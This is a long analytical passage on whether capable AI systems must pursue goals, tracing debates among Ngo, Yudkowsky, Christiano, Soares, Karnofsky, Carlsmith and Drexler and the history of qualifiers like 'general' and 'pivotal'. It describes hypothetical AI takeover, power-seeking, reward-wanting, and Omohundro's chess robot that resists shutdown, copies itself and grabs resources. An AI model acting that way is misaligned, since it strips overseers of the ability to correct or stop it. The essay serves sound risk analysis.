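Ngo gave an early version of this view in September 2021, in a summary included in Ngo and Yudkowsky. He thought AIs would probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at alignment research, before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power, because training selects much less for seeking power. Our ancestors, by contrast, had to survive in a harsh environment and compete in groups that rewarded power, while natural selection hardly favoured scientific talent. Ngo concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should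 be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense. But he said that until Ngo knew what the science and the takeover have in common, Ngo would "systematically overestimate" how far anyone could push the science without getting the takeover. Yudkowsky may well be right about the direction of Ngo's error, but his argument doesn't show how large it is. Someone who doesn't know what the two have in common can't tell whether to shrink the gap between them by a tenth or to nothing.

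Yudkowsky himself allowed for a small gap. He thought that a "village idiot"-level AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that would destroy the world if somebody ran it with more computing power, so even a real gap might leave little time to use it.

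Ngo suggested estimating the gap by comparing the extra reward that an AI designing nanotechnology gets from starting to model humans with the extra reward it gets from becoming a better engineer. If modelling humans adds little, training puts little pressure on the AI to learn it. Yudkowsky replied with his handaxe example, arguing that a skill can emerge without being rewarded directly, as nuclear engineering did.

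Later that month, Ngo wrote that AIs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected those problems to need. He expected this trend to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. On this view, AlphaFold 2 is one of several cases in which people overestimated how much generality a hard problem needs. However, the games had fixed rules and protein folding had an archive of answers, so the trend is weaker evidence about problems that have neither.

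Yudkowsky had already granted that a superhuman theorem prover might need no goals. He was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem, before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachinery. He called the two "legitimately different orders of problem".

They also disagreed about how suddenly generality appears. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to cite the sharp difference between humans and chimpanzees, and argued that the two species have very similar brains and diverged too recently for humans to have evolved a major new way of thinking. He thought chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but never had a culture that rewarded them for applying it to technology, and that AIs should not get the same sudden boost because they learn from human culture from the start. Beth Barnes, another participant, pointed out that predicting the world and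 influencing it might have more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. If so, the gap Ngo hoped for could be narrow even if he was right about chimpanzees.

Ngo admitted that his view deserved less credit for being post hoc, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's before OpenAI's GPT models appeared.

### How agentic is the first AI that can do X?

In a later online discussion, Ngo took an argument that any AI able to cure cancer would be dangerously agentic and replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer more like taking over the galaxy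 than like beating a chess grandmaster.

Ngo was asking how agentic the *first* AI that can do a task will be. A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI might do terrible things when asked to play chess, but this is no evidence that playing chess well requires such an AI. Safety depends on whether a less agentic AI can do the task earlier.

This wording avoids a dispute over definitions. When Shah summarised Ngo as proposing "narrow AI", Ngo objected that he would not call all the systems he had in mind narrow. He noted that humans are generally intelligent, yet general intelligence at their level doesn't by itself destroy the world. Two people can argue indefinitely about whether an AI biologist is "general", because each can choose what the word means. But they disagree about the order of two events if one expects AI to cure a particular cancer before any AI starts pursuing outcomes that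 nobody gave it, and the other expects the reverse. They still have to agree on what would count as each event, but not on what "general" means.

Yudkowsky had already accepted much of this framing. He told Ngo that a lot of his concern was "about what happens first", and that how soon a skill generalises to taking over the world depends on the skill. He thought theorem-proving would probably generalise that far relatively late, and that profitable or world-saving tasks were much more worrying. So he and Ngo roughly agreed about both ends of the list. They mainly disagreed about alignment research, which fell in the middle. Ngo hoped that fairly safe AIs could do it, while Yudkowsky compared asking for systems that are weak enough to be safe but can still do world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water".

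One reader suggested that a task is safe to automate if it is easy or has little to do with the real world. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty, rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky.

His own answer relied on comparative advantage. Humans took over the world long before they could prove the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to doing mathematics. AIs trained on science might develop these abilities in the opposite order. Another reader objected that humans might have proved the hypothesis sooner if they had cared more about it. A fairer comparison would be between a history in which humanity's main goal was mathematics and one in which it was conquest.

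The same problem arises with AI. The order in which AIs acquire abilities depends partly on what companies pay for, so the first AI to cure a cancer might be agentic only because its developer's customers wanted agents. That would confirm Yudkowsky's forecast without showing that the cure required agency.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

Christiano made a similar demand in 2023, when Soares argued that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are nearly the same fact. Christiano agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but thought Soares had overstated the connection. He wrote that AI was getting better at increasingly long tasks, so if it still showed little sign of wanting anything, people who had expected otherwise should change their minds at least a little. He asked Soares to name a task that AI would not be able to do until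 it wanted things. He suspected the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had "10x'd the pace of R&D".

A defender replied with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the next models to come up with the indirect answers that alignment researchers later invented, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This is a real forecast about originality, but a model could pass the test without wanting anything, so the forecast doesn't meet Christiano's request.

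Christiano also thought Soares's argument shifted between two senses of "want". By Soares's definition, a language model wants whatever a user asks it to achieve, so the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Arguments about AI risk depend on an AI having wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thought moving from one sense to the other looked like "a sleight of hand". A defender proposed keeping Soares's definition and asking separately how visible and controllable an AI's wants will be.

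Christiano did expect some dangerous wants. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. He also thought that this tendency grows with competence, and that every new language model provides evidence about it. This is a version of the gradient form of the thesis, based on reward instead of task length.

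Another reader described how an AI could complete long projects without having long-term goals. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and during training a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The AI might learn to aim only for a good rating for the next hour, whatever happens to the project. It would probably do somewhat worse than an AI trained on final results, since the rater will misjudge some good moves. If the difference is small, companies could use such AIs for long projects.

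### Imitating Alice

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, describes a more detailed case that he and Soares discussed. They imagined a language model with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3, and assumed that learning to predict text had made it capable of important alignment research. About ten more training episodes would then teach it to act exactly like a particular researcher, Alice. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

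Soares expected the real imitation to be dangerous. At first, the model can predict Alice from shallow patterns, such as her habit of moving on to another artificial neuron after she finishes studying one. Eventually she has decoded every neuron and has to decide what to do next, and the model can only predict her then if it has general habits like removing obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering its aims. Without them, it might decode the first neuron again.

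Soares thought a model would learn these habits long before it reliably learned Alice's scruples, because human text is full of people overcoming obstacles but has few examples of how decent people behave when they could conquer the world. He also thought that mistakes in the habits tend to get corrected, since a model can notice that it is losing options, while nothing similar corrects mistakes in its scruples. He was about 85 per cent confident of this outcome, which Karnofsky thought possible but much less likely. Karnofsky had chosen a method that gives the model no extra push towards superhuman ambition and few chances to learn that merely looking safe is enough.

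Karnofsky said that even a 20 per cent chance of the method producing a safe and powerful AI would make it realistic to hope that the first such systems turn out safe by luck, because developers could use many similar methods. At 10 per cent or less, he would conclude that people needed a big advance in safety research. So someone can take this third view seriously while thinking that Soares is probably right about any one method.

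### Carlsmith on motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that AIs may have alien motives, and that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But he argues that useful AIs need to follow instructions safely, at least at the intermediate capability levels where they could help people make the next generation safe. He doesn't think they need goals that would be safe to pursue as hard as possible.

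Carlsmith distinguishes motives about outcomes from motives about the action itself. Someone who refuses on principle to lie will refuse today even if this means telling five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies. Similarly, an AI could ask only whether its next action follows its instructions. It would then let people shut it down, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. If someone told it to make money over ten years, it would search for profitable actions to follow that instruction. It would fit the formula *S(R(a))* while doing the job, but its user would have supplied *S*.

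Carlsmith also thinks that an AI with some long-term ambition might still not try to take over. It would weigh what it could gain against its dislike of the methods and the consequences of failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI values success at 10, failure at −5, and using the methods at −2 whether or not it succeeds. If it has a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 − 2 = −2.5, so it does not try. At 99 per cent the expected value is 7.85, so it does. The AI has the same motives in both cases but more power in the second. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a situation like the second case, which need not hold at intermediate levels of capability.

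Yudkowsky could reply that any constraint makes an AI less effective. Carlsmith accepts this, and expects people to want some AIs that pursue results years in the future. An AI with a rule against lying might find a way to take over without technically lying. It will break the rule when enough is at stake if the rule carries too little weight, and may be too cautious to be useful if the rule carries too much. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power when they are smarter than humans and have strange motives, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

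Much therefore depends on how much the constraints reduce an AI's usefulness. Jaan Tallinn, who took part in the 2021 debate, remarked that people prefer to deal with agents who follow rules, because they are easier to trust, and will happily accept a "competence tax" in return. Companies may choose constrained AIs if this tax is small, but Yudkowsky's expectation about which AIs come first looks more plausible if it is large.

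### Drexler's composed systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that highly capable AI has to be a single agent. In *The Resource Frame*, substantially revised in January 2026, he contrasts training with evolution. Natural selection keeps organisms that survive and reproduce, while AI developers keep parameters, designs and data that improve performance on tasks. The developers' selection process doesn't reward a system for staying in existence. He argues that this produces "responsive agency" by default, meaning that the AI applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

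Drexler proposes dividing large projects among many such systems. Some models would draft plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them. Further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. He compares this to how organisations already work, and believes that responsive agency remains viable "at all capability levels". This goes further than the others, who mostly expect trouble at some level of capability. He does not deny that AIs can pursue goals, which they may learn from human text or from some kinds of reinforcement learning.

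Drexler says that his opponents need a universal claim, that dangerous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs to show only that there is some safe way to build capable AI. This argument works against anyone who says that capable AI must be a goal-pursuing agent. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the first systems that present methods would produce, and a safe design can exist without being the first one built. To answer Yudkowsky, Drexler would have to show that composed systems can compete with single agents.

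Soares raised another difficulty in his 2021 notes when he argued that a group of humans and AIs that keeps revising its plans can be consequentialist as a whole, insofar as the plans work. If a hundred models get a bridge built despite strikes and floods, the group wants the bridge in the behaviourist sense even if no single model does. Drexler can answer that people choose the target and can cancel the bridge. But this protects them only while they understand the plans they approve, and Shah's optimism about written plans depends on the same understanding.

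### Between the other two views

People who hold this third view agree with the defenders that large achievements in an unpredictable world need some search over outcomes, and most of them expect the danger to grow with capability. They also agree with the critics that nobody has shown where the danger begins, and that Soares's definition of wanting makes his claim look stronger than it is.

However, they are vague about what "agentic" means. Ngo once wrote that what people mean by agency is "not far off" being comparatively good at tasks like taking over the world. On that definition, saying that an AI could be brilliant at science without being very agentic is close to saying that it could be better at science than at takeover, which is about as near to a tautology as Soares's claim.

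The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* draws a more useful distinction between pursuing a goal flexibly and having preferences about the world that stay the same in every context, last beyond the current task and guide plans. A rat that has learned to press a lever three steps away will walk six steps if someone moves it further back, and a more flexible rat will also get around obstacles. The essay predicts that future AIs will be goal-directed in this way, but that training probably won't give them such lasting preferences by default. The first AI to cure a cancer could be highly agentic in the rat's sense without having any of these preferences.

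"Higher" is also vague, since neither Ngo's "strongly superhuman" understanding nor Carlsmith's "intermediate" capability marks a definite level. Ngo also thought most of the risk came from AIs that learn mainly through open-ended reinforcement learning, which he expected to take a long time because feedback from the real world is slow. Someone who agrees with him could count every well-behaved model as evidence for a high threshold and blame every badly behaved one on its training. To rule this out, they would have to say in advance which tasks they expect AI to master before it seeks power, and under what kind of training.

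## Whether the limits were stated before AlphaFold and other narrow systems

DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 in 2020. Programs that beat people at a single task are much older. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Someone who wrote "general" in 2008 could not have been reacting to AlphaFold, but could have been reacting to Deep Blue.

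A limit written with chess programs in mind may not cover AlphaFold 2. Deep Blue searched for moves with good outcomes, so it fits even the unrestricted thesis. It was a problem only for people who expected a strong chess player to defend itself or seize resources. AlphaFold 2 is harder to reconcile with the thesis because it doesn't compare actions at all.

### The chess robot that resists

Among early writers, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro came closest to stating no limit. He argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gather resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro wrote that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He revised the paper in January 2008 and published it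 in a conference volume the next month.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation from 3 March 2008, Omohundro (2009) made the claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system". He included "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", which makes "sufficiently powerful" sound less like a limit. But he may have meant what those systems would become, since he expected them to change through learning and self-improvement.

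In the same talk he defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". He therefore assumes that his robot has a goal and argues about what follows from that. AlphaFold 2 doesn't meet the definition, so it can't refute him. But because his definition already includes a goal, most of his argument doesn't support the claim that capable systems will pursue goals.

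Omohundro's remarks on self-improvement come closer to that claim. He thought that an AI able to inspect its own structure would remove wasteful inconsistencies from itself until it behaved like the rational agent of economics. To do this, the AI must be able to model itself and predict the effects of changing itself, which Deep Blue could not do. His argument therefore implies a limit that excludes chess programs, though he never presented it as one and his favourite example obscured it.

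Omohundro kept using the chess example for years. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, calls it a "rational chess robot". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) reduces the argument to an agent that aims to play good chess and can't do so if someone turns it off. It concludes that "chess robots should be self-protective", without mentioning generality or power. By then, chess programs had been beating champions for nearly two decades without showing self-protective behavior.

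Readers differed on which AIs Omohundro's paper was about. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a hostile blog post from Utrecht University, took it to be about AIs "of the kind we already have". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, restated it as a claim about "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design".

The chess robot also led to an online argument in which a defender added the generality qualifier in reply to a critic. The critic said that Omohundro's argument was false of chess programs, which play better than any human and have a simple goal, but do nothing of the kind Omohundro described. The defender answered that such programs are not very intelligent, since many definitions of intelligence require generality. He agreed that Omohundro had handled this point badly, but thought the idea defensible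 "provided that 'sufficiently powerful' is taken to imply general intelligence".

This looks like a textbook case of narrowing a claim to remove a counterexample, though the defender and others also gave a reason for it: a chess program cannot model anything beyond the board and can hardly sense or affect the world outside it. One participant expected unintended routes to a goal to become more likely the more flexible an AI is and the more of the world it can sense, which is an early version of the gradient form of the thesis. The reason fits chess programs well, but it doesn't explain why a program can predict protein structures without searching for actions. Nobody in the exchange was discussing that kind of program, and they mentioned no narrow system newer than chess programs.

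### "Cross-domain" and "general", 2008 to 2016

Yudkowsky used a word for breadth, "cross-domain", well before the 2021 debate. On 28 October 2008 he defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization in a blog post titled *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He measured a system's optimization power by the share of possible outcomes that the system would like at least as much as the one it brings about, with a smaller share meaning more power. He then proposed dividing that power by the resources the system uses.

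If only one outcome in about a million is as good as the one a system achieves, its optimization power is 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A chess program and an engineer could both score 20 bits, and dividing by the resources each used wouldn't show whether either could do anything else. A commenter pointed out that the formula covered "efficient" and "optimizer" but not "cross-domain". The economist Robin Hanson objected that even dividing by resources made little sense, since nobody had said how to add up such different inputs.

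So "general" was part of Yudkowsky's definition twelve years before AlphaFold 2, though he gave no way to measure generality. His follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also included generality when they defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

The 2008 definition helps the thesis less than its date suggests. It defines intelligence as steering outcomes in many domains, so AlphaFold 2 doesn't qualify, both because it is narrow and because it doesn't steer. Under that definition, saying that intelligent systems steer outcomes only repeats the definition. Another commenter saw this problem at the time. He imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly optimal course of action. He would call it intelligent, though it isn't steering the future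 towards any target of its own.

Karnofsky made a similar objection in 2012, when he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. He criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes, although it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize.

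Karnofsky also sketched, in a few lines of code, how a vastly more capable Google Maps might work. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it, and shows the user the action with the highest score. This procedure is nearly identical to *S(R(a))*, so Karnofsky's tool, like Ngo's planner, satisfies the thesis without carrying out its own plans. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI that only recommends actions is safe, but hardly about whether a capable system would search.

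In his reply, Yudkowsky described AGI as solving "general cross-domain" problems and said he would build the ordinary Google Maps from standard path-finding methods. He also discussed Rubik's Cube, where computer scientists had needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. No unaided brain can match that program. Yudkowsky credited the people, who had understood the deep structure of the cube and then invented a program to exploit it. He and Soares now make much the same point about AlphaFold 2 when they credit biologists with the steering. Yudkowsky was therefore crediting people for what a superhuman narrow program does at least eight years before AlphaFold 2.

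Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the plainest statement of the limit before AlphaFold. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, he noted that bats, calculators and chess programs already outperform humans in narrow domains. He thought specialised systems would have many uses, but that additional profound issues arise "only with the prospect of machine intellects that have enough general intelligence" to replace humans in every domain.

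The calculator is relevant because, like AlphaFold 2 and unlike Deep Blue, it doesn't search for actions. Bostrom had thus set aside goalless superhuman machines before AlphaFold existed. But his claim was about which machines raise the profound issues, and someone can agree that only general AI raises them without believing that general AI works by searching over outcomes.

Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition, from the mid-2010s, contains a limited version of the thesis and one with almost no limit. According to its summary, many alignment problems arise when an AI becomes a consequentialist "across particular interesting domains". Further down, the entry raises the worry that consequentialism may to some extent be a default outcome of "optimizing anything hard enough". AlphaFold 2 counts somewhat against that wording, because DeepMind optimized it very hard for accuracy and it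 shows no sign of planning. The next paragraph of the entry narrows the claim to policies, designs or answers selected from "a sufficiently general space". An earlier draft gave the example of enormous recurrent neural networks, an older design for handling sequences.

A little later, the entry raises another possibility, introduced with "perhaps", that an AI might need to be consequentialist in some internal respects to be smart enough to do "sufficiently useful things". This is the closest statement to the restricted thesis in the record from before AlphaFold, because it puts a condition on the system and draws a conclusion about how the system thinks.

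The entry makes a stronger claim about imitation. According to Arbital, building an AI that copies a human doesn't avoid consequentialism if the human reasons that way, because the AI "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere." The claim has no "perhaps" and doesn't require the imitator to be general, though a good imitation of a human would have to be.

Yudkowsky also published at least one summary without the qualifiers "general" or "pivotal". In March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's victory, the economist Bryan Caplan answered a list of statements that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. The first two, as quoted in Caplan (2016), are that AIs are not automatically nice and that an AI need not hate people to hurt them. But Yudkowsky wrote only that means-end reasoning "can be deployed" for any goal. This is a claim about what is possible, so AlphaFold 2 is not a counterexample.

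### Where "pivotal" came from

The qualifier "pivotal" is newer. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates Arbital's entry on the term to 2015. Until November 2021, the entry applied the term to any event that makes a large difference a billion years later, including an AI taking over the universe. That month, an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, restricted the term to good events, which was how people had come to use it.

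The older wording already listed curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market as non-pivotal. It also gave Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of AI that is perfectly safe but can't do anything pivotal, so Yudkowsky's 2021 joke about a very safe rock was not new.

Arbital introduced the term "pivotal" to stop people from rationalizing their research priorities. It called "pivotal" a *guarded* term, one that people will want to stretch and shouldn't. For example, someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write about robotic cars putting truck drivers out of work, and justify this by arguing that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. The strict definition was meant to block such arguments, not to protect a theory of minds from counterexamples.

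Even so, the old entry connected "pivotal" to the theory in two ways. It suggested thinking of an *advanced agent* as one with enough cognitive capacity to cause a pivotal event, and Arbital listed consequentialism among the properties of advanced agents. It also asserted, well before AlphaFold but without argument, that "most interesting things require general cognitive capabilities". This is close to the further premise a defender needs to draw a conclusion about cognition from pivotal power.

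Hardly anyone used the term "pivotal act" at first. The LessWrong writer who dated the entry only started hearing people discuss pivotal acts in 2020, and thought the term spread quickly when MIRI published the 2021 debates. He complained that by then people were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter objected to the concept, saying it introduces "an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions". He argued that once people sort acts into pivotal and not pivotal, they start sorting AIs into strong and weak, and overlook everything in between.

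### The record in order

The table gives the wording of each text, the narrow systems its author knew about, and the job the wording did there.

| Date | Text | Qualifying words | Narrow systems the author mentioned or knew | Definition or aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Omohundro, talk | "Sufficiently powerful", but "including all the systems we have discussed" | Chess machines | Aside |
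| October 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* | "Cross-domain" | Deep Blue | Definition of intelligence |
| 2012 | Yudkowsky, reply to Karnofsky | "General cross-domain" | Deep Blue, Google Maps, Rubik's Cube solvers | Description of AGI |
| 2014 | Bostrom, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* | "Enough general intelligence" | Calculators, chess programs | Explicit limit on which AIs raise profound issues |
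| 2015, revised November 2021 | Arbital on pivotal acts | "Pivotal" | Google Maps | Definition |
| Mid-2010s | Arbital on consequentialist cognition | "Across particular interesting domains"; also "anything hard enough" | Chess programs, a Pong player | Both asides |
| January 2016 | Omohundro, blog post | None | Chess programs | – |
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky, in Caplan | None in the first two statements | Chess programs, probably AlphaGo | – |
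| September 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky | "Shallow", "by default" | AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 | Replies to questions |

Both qualifiers are older than AlphaFold, "general" by ten years and "pivotal" by about three, so defenders did not invent them to excuse AlphaFold. But both are newer than Deep Blue, and a critic can still say that "general" was used to excuse chess programs, as it plainly was in the online argument about Omohundro.

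The evidence is weaker that these words limited the claim that capable systems must search. Bostrom and the Arbital summary limit when the thesis is a cause for worry, and the 2008 post limits the meaning of "intelligence". Only the hedged sentence about "sufficiently useful things" limits that claim. Unqualified statements were still appearing in 2016, so a reader could understandably have thought the claim covered every capable AI.

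The word "general" was already in place, but nobody in the record said beforehand which problems a system could solve without being general. In a later session of the 2021 debates, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind", and added that his model of the future doesn't normally produce such predictions. In the terms of the sodium-lamp example, the theory left the boundary of "general" as a free parameter.

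### What Yudkowsky exempted in 2021

Mathematics was exempted first under "pivotal" and later under "general". Arbital had already classed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as non-pivotal when the claim that a superhuman prover might not need deep thought at all appeared in a reply to Ngo on 5 September 2021.

Yudkowsky did not start with an exemption. When Ngo first brought up the goalless theorem prover, Yudkowsky told him that he was predictably underestimating how much proving theorems has in common with making handaxes and manipulating humans. Sixteen minutes later, after Ngo had pressed him on how much room there might be between useful and dangerous levels of intelligence, Yudkowsky described a case that his model "does not rule out". (The abc conjecture and the aliens come from this answer.)

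He imagined a "shallow mind" that learns huge numbers of patterns for proofs by playing against itself. It would never abstract mathematics as deeply as humans do, but it would remember so much and search so deeply that it could prove one theorem mildly beyond human reach. He wasn't sure this would work.

The concession covers only a shallow prover, and Ngo replied that he had been thinking of a mind that understands mathematics *more* deeply than humans. Yudkowsky had also said about twenty minutes earlier that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little", so he concedes little by saying that it doesn't rule out such a prover.

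Still, the two answers fit together if depth is what matters. A system that proves theorems the way humans do would be using machinery that transfers to other things, unlike one that relies on sheer quantity of patterns. But the date is a problem, because by September 2021 Yudkowsky had already seen AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. In another part of Ngo and Yudkowsky, he told Ngo that he "sure shifted a lot over events like Alpha Zero". None of his earlier texts in the record uses "shallow" to explain how a machine could be superhuman at a hard problem, though his praise in 2012 for people who grasp the deep structure of a puzzle hints at the idea. So the breadth qualifier came before the narrow systems of the deep learning era, but the depth qualifier, which the explanation now mostly relies on, came after them.

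In a later session, Yudkowsky added to the list of things a shallow system might do. Ngo asked about a future GPT that could debate an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read online. Ngo said the latter, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI could do this without being able to do science. He compared GPT-3's skill at remixing sentences about economics to a calculator's skill at arithmetic. Once AI can do something at all, he said, we should expect it to soon do more of it than the whole human species.

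Ngo then observed that Yudkowsky's model didn't rule out narrow AIs writing scientific papers that get good reviews, since Yudkowsky doesn't trust reviewers. Yudkowsky agreed, then found a report that three MIT students had already fooled scientific journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo called the position reasonable but said it made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

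Yudkowsky did say that a shallow system would not do real science, invent a handaxe that nobody had seen before, or design nanotechnology. Ngo asked how good at science an AI could become through gradient descent without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below the level of a "village idiot". Ngo called that a strong prediction, and Yudkowsky said he hadn't thought much about the question before. This exchange, from the year after AlphaFold 2, is one of the few places in the record where he says where the boundary lies.

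### The protein-folding forecast

In a comment on the published version of his September 2021 chat with invited guests, Yudkowsky wrote that he was on record as early as 2008 as expecting superintelligences to solve protein folding. He said some people had asked how he knew it was solvable, and that AlphaFold 2 then solved it "far below the level of superintelligence".

Elsewhere he said that in 2008, predicting protein structure had seemed to him the hardest or least likely step on a superintelligence's path to nanotechnology. He had therefore argued only that a superintelligence could pick proteins that fold in especially predictable ways and solve those, and had not relied on its solving the proteins found in nature. He now argues that the style of doubt that leads people to question whether a superintelligence could design nanotechnology would have led them in 2008 to call AlphaFold 2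 impossible.

This forecast was right that the problem could be solved, and a superintelligence presumably can do whatever AlphaFold 2 can. But it was a poor guide to how much intelligence the problem needs, because a program that can't do anything else solved what Yudkowsky considered the hardest step for a superintelligence. He came close to admitting this when he said that in 2008 it would have been "a very strange prediction" that machine learning would solve natural proteins before AGI, by a kind of brute statistical force, while even a superintelligence could not design nanotechnology. Anyone who had predicted this, he wrote, "would now have a leg to stand on".

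A forecast can be vindicated and still be badly placed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three people in 2008 each divide their confidence among three possibilities.

| Forecaster | A narrow program will solve folding | Only a far more general AI will | Nothing will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about superintelligence | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Believer in narrow AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

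AlphaFold 2 is the outcome in the first column. It favours the optimist over the sceptic by a factor of two, and the believer in narrow AI over the optimist by a factor of five. Yudkowsky compares himself with the sceptics, who did exist. His critics on the consequentialism thesis are more like the believer in narrow AI than the sceptic, although it is hard to find anyone who had taken the believer's position on folding in 2008.

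The forecast wasn't about goals, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the thesis, but it does bear on the free parameter. In 2008 Yudkowsky discussed protein folding as a problem for superintelligence. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, a smarter-than-human planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and humans couldn't check that the protein would fold as promised. By 2021 the boundary had moved, and he regarded structure prediction as something a safe, narrow program does and designing nanotechnology as the problem that needs a different kind of mind.

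A defender can answer that predicting the structures of natural proteins and designing new ones were always separate problems. One reader pointed out that AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins from other species, which help show which parts of the chain end up next to each other. A protein invented from scratch has no such relatives. Yudkowsky agreed that on this view AlphaFold 2 had not solved the full problem, in which someone specifies a chemical function and gets back a protein that performs it in a wet, crowded environment. He said the full problem was the one that matters for nanotechnology.

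That is consistent with his claim against the sceptics, provided that they doubted structure prediction. It also makes AlphaFold 2 weaker support for his views on nanotechnology than the first comment implied. Another reader added that the program still makes many errors on some types of protein, and that errors accumulate if a designer has only one attempt. A design with 20 parts, each 95 per cent likely to be right, works about 36 per cent of the time.

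Yudkowsky has also argued that AI's success at folding was predictable. He reasons that proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found new ones that do, so the physical forces involved must be fairly well behaved, and a machine with enough data should be able to learn the pattern. A critic on LessWrong accepts the conclusion but rejects the reasoning, because evolution had billions of years and a vast number of parallel trials, so its success shows nothing about how quickly an algorithm can solve the problem. In standard mathematical models, folding an arbitrary chain is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

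The critique instead argues that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because it learned the tiny, highly regular subset of possible proteins that life uses. That subset is built from a few thousand families of shapes, and biologists have sampled it well. In the critic's words, "The problem is not hard, it's just big." He goes too far when he adds that such a program is guaranteed to fail on anything outside the subset. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a protein that no organism makes is not necessarily one of them.

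The critic's explanation of why folding was learnable helps the defenders more than Yudkowsky's does. If Yudkowsky is right that the reason was well-behaved physics, much of chemistry and engineering should be learnable too, and narrow programs might achieve a great deal. If the critic is right that the reason was a compact domain with plenty of examples, memorised patterns should suffice for folding, and the argument from unfamiliar obstacles never applied to it. But the critic was writing after AlphaFold 2. In 2008 anyone could have looked up how many structures the Protein Data Bank held and how few families they fell into, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky or the people he was arguing with used those facts to predict that a narrow program would be enough.

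## Whether generality and pivotal power can be measured independently

Nobody said beforehand which problems need a general mind, so anyone who tests the restricted thesis today has to decide which systems count as general without looking at whether they pursue goals. If *C* is part of what *G* means in *(H and G) → C*, the thesis is true by definition, because a system would have to search for actions to count as general.

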